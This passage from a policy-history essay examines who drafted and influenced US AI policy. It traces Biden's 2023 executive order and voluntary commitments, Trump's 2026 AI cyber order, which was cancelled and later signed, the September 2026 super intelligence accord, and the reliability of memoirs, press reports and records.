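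At the signing, Harris put the order's breadth in moral terms. Speaking first, she said that leaders in government, civil society and business have a duty to protect the public from harm and to see that everyone can benefit from AI (Biden, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). A ceremonial speech like this is good evidence of what she and Biden wanted credit for, but it doesn't reliably show who wrote the text.

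A critic could call the same breadth indecision. Pirate Wires wrote that the Biden White House was "perpetually of two minds about the AI industry" and doubted that everyone writing the policy considered American leadership a priority. If that is right, the leaders' achievement was getting people with different aims to accept one document, perhaps by postponing some of the disagreements.

If AI had remained a staff-level issue, the July commitments would have been much less likely. A mid-level adviser can't easily bring four chief executives to a meeting with the vice president, and the companies would have had less reason to make promises to an official who could not follow up.

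Zients and Reed may account for the speed and breadth of the White House's response, but almost any chief of staff would have had to respond after ChatGPT came out.

### What outside experts added

The companies were essential to the commitments, because each had to accept the text before signing. Without their agreement, the White House could have published requests, but no company would have been committed to them.

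The case that outsiders influenced the order depends mainly on the drafts that RAND's staff reportedly supplied. Without RAND, the NSC staff could still have written a rule based on compute, since they already had the idea and the main proposals were public. They might have chosen a lower threshold, as the European Union did. The provisions on gene synthesis, which most closely match Alstott's testimony, might have been less detailed.

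Taking away all outside research would change much more. The compute group's main evidence was a paper by OpenAI researchers, and Buchanan had come from a university centre. Technical staff and outside experts read the same work, knew one another and moved between the same institutions. The distinction between the two groups matters more for judging whether a funder had improper influence than for explaining why the order measured compute, since either group could have supplied the idea.

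### The order that Trump cancelled in May 2026

Trump's White House went through a similar exercise in 2026, and reporters covered the disputes within days. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

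The draft order was much milder. Its main provision on AI companies was a voluntary scheme to give federal agencies early access to the most capable models. Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* that access could begin up to 90 days before release, and that officials had begun giving the industry details on 19 May. The National Security Agency would have led a classified process to decide which models were covered.

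The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), a Lawfare commentary, quoted an official who said that David Sacks had called Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his post as the White House's AI "czar" earlier in the year but still advised the president.

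Sacks reportedly told Trump in a call that some in the industry feared the voluntary review would turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Another source said Trump simply hated regulation, so the call may have confirmed what he already thought.

Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, then revived the order with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Aides worked through the weekend. Trump's advisers met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone, and Trump agreed that night. Aides finished the wording the next morning, and Trump signed the order that day.

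The main change was to cut the early access period from 90 days to 30. WIRED and CSIS both found that the rest of the text was largely the same. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* gave Sacks more credit. Its source said that Sacks had also secured a voluntary framework and, with Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for a sentence ruling out compulsory licensing.

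But the leaked May draft was already voluntary and, as quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein, contained the same sentence on licensing. Either Sacks and Baasch had won those points before 21 May, or the source overstated what they gained from the delay.

The origin of the draft is also uncertain. Its early-access scheme extended testing agreements that the Commerce Department had signed with AI companies. The scheme also resembled a proposal that Frazier had published with Dean Ball after Ball left the White House. As with Alstott's 2023 testimony, the resemblance does not prove that the drafters used the proposal.

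### What the cancellation reveals about 2023

In 2026, different people had the power to write a draft order and to stop it. A call from Sacks, who had left his White House post, helped to halt an order that the staff thought was finished. The staff still kept most of their text, though they gave up 60 days of the review period. The cancellation alone would suggest that Sacks controlled the policy, but his influence on the final text may be hard to see.

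The comparison helps to explain why technical advisers value what Buchanan and Ball both called "top cover", or protection by senior people. Buchanan said that Sullivan, Reed and ultimately Biden gave it to his group "at every turn". This support leaves little trace in a document, but without it the staff's work could have ended as abruptly as the first version of Trump's order. In 2023 the chief of staff's office was running the project, and Biden had gone through the text with his aides days before signing, so an opponent who called on the last morning would have found that the president already knew the order and his closest aides were committed to it.

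The parallel fails because Trump's order dealt mostly with cyber security and asked companies for voluntary cooperation, while Biden's made some reports compulsory and covered much of domestic policy. Seven leading developers had also signed Biden's commitments before his order appeared, so they had less reason to be surprised.

The two presidents also ran their staffs differently. Ball said that Trump preferred to govern through cabinet secretaries he knew well. OSTP had 25 or 30 people when Ball left, and he had heard that it had 150 under Biden. Trump's order chose the Treasury to lead a new centre to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and had departments with more cyber expertise consult. It also gave Wiles a part in deciding which models were covered. CSIS took this as a sign that the administration was putting political expertise ahead of technical expertise.

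The evidence also differs, because officials who had lost the argument in May 2026 had a reason to talk to reporters, whereas the best reporting on 2023 relies on officials who had won. Officials could have raised and settled a last-minute objection to Biden's order without the press finding out. Frazier and Rozenshtein blamed the 2026 episode on the lack of any reliable process for settling disagreements about AI. Reed's regular meetings were such a process, but an orderly process also gives outsiders fewer disputes to observe.

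### The voluntary accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. All the companies except SpaceXAI had joined Biden's commitments by September 2023. The accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check that they work, outside audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them.

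Sanger traced the basic approach to Biden's commitments and found one significant addition. The companies agreed to let outside experts work inside their development process, with the power to raise the alarm. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had included this idea in an essay a few weeks earlier, but it had already circulated for some time and drew on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors at nuclear sites.

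Outside influence is easier to see here than in any of the 2023 commitments. A company's chief executive made a proposal in public, and a similar promise appeared in a presidential document within weeks. In 2023 the companies submitted their ideas privately, so nobody outside the talks can trace a clause to a company's proposal.

Even so, the public does not know who drafted the accord. Sacks praised it and said that only Trump could have brought the leaders of the top companies together. That credits Trump with convening the companies but leaves open who wrote the accord, much as the accounts of 2023 do for Biden.

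Power over AI policy continued to shift after the signing. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work, with a report due in 120 days, about 1 February 2027. The group had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That month, Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI* said Wiles and Bessent were alert to the risks but judged that opponents of regulation, including Sacks, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, had so far prevailed.

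In November, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story raised concerns about the centre's independence. Buchanan had gained influence in 2023 by moving closer to the chief of staff, but his job was to advise the president. Staff who test AI models need outsiders to trust their results, so similar closeness to the White House can weaken them.

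### How far to trust the sources

Former officials tend to share credit generously. Buchanan has praised Sullivan, Kelly and Nelson, and he credited Chhabra and Khan with work on the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises American chip factories. He said that he deserved no credit for that law, a remark that is more useful than the praise because he had nothing to gain from it. These tributes credit many people with helping but don't identify who wrote any particular clause.

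Participants also simplify their accounts over time. In late 2025 Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a small group had believed in 2021 that computing power was important but could not prove it to anyone. In an NPR interview of 23 November 2026, published as KJZZ's *Ex-White House AI adviser weighs in on national security* (2026), he said "we came into office in 2021 with the conviction" that AI would get very powerful. A listener could easily take "we" to mean the whole administration. The earlier account is more detailed and less flattering to the government, so it is probably closer to the truth.

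Leaders had reasons to claim foresight. Harris said at the signing that she and Biden had been working on AI before generative AI drew worldwide attention, and Buchanan said the same to the Washington AI Network in 2024. The chip controls and the Blueprint support this claim, but early interest in AI is not evidence of an early plan for section 4.2.

Critics who suspect hidden influence disagree about what it achieved. Ted Cruz suspected that a network of donors and experts had produced too much regulation. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, written for the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog, Dardari (2026) argued that AI companies hire former officials to obtain lax rules and profitable contracts. The order required reports from the largest companies but gave nobody the power to stop a release, so its content fits either suspicion. Both critics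 also infer what happened in meetings from people's careers and connections, which are easier to document.

Press reports from the time are most reliable on dates, attendance and who ran the meetings, but much less so on authorship, because reporters depended on the officials involved for that information.

Two participants, Buchanan and his NSC staff colleague Tantum Collins, published *The Bitter Struggle* (Buchanan and Collins, 2026) on 17 November. In its advertising copy, their publisher says that they "helped shape President Biden's decisions" in the Oval Office, and that the book takes readers into the Situation Room, where cabinet secretaries debated China's access to AI technology. The copy does not mention the 2023 order. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, a summary of a podcast interview about the book, concentrates on China, chips, cyber attacks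 and the difficulty of regulating private companies.

*Biden to publish another memoir after midterm elections* (Knox, 2026) reports that Biden chose the same day for his memoir, *Promise Me, America*. He approved the order, so he could say which arguments persuaded him, though he has at least as much stake in how the story is told as his staff do.

The drafts would be better evidence than any memoir. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request Biden's records from 20 January 2030, five years after he left office. He can restrict certain categories, including confidential advice from his aides, until as late as January 2037. Memos from Reed or Buchanan about the order probably count as confidential advice. A congressional committee can request records earlier if it needs them for its work, but Biden can still claim privilege.

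People can already request related records from OSTP, the Office of Management and Budget and the Commerce Department under the Freedom of Information Act. Those offices can withhold drafts and internal advice, so an early request is more likely to produce calendars, contracts and emails with outsiders than marked-up copies of section 4.
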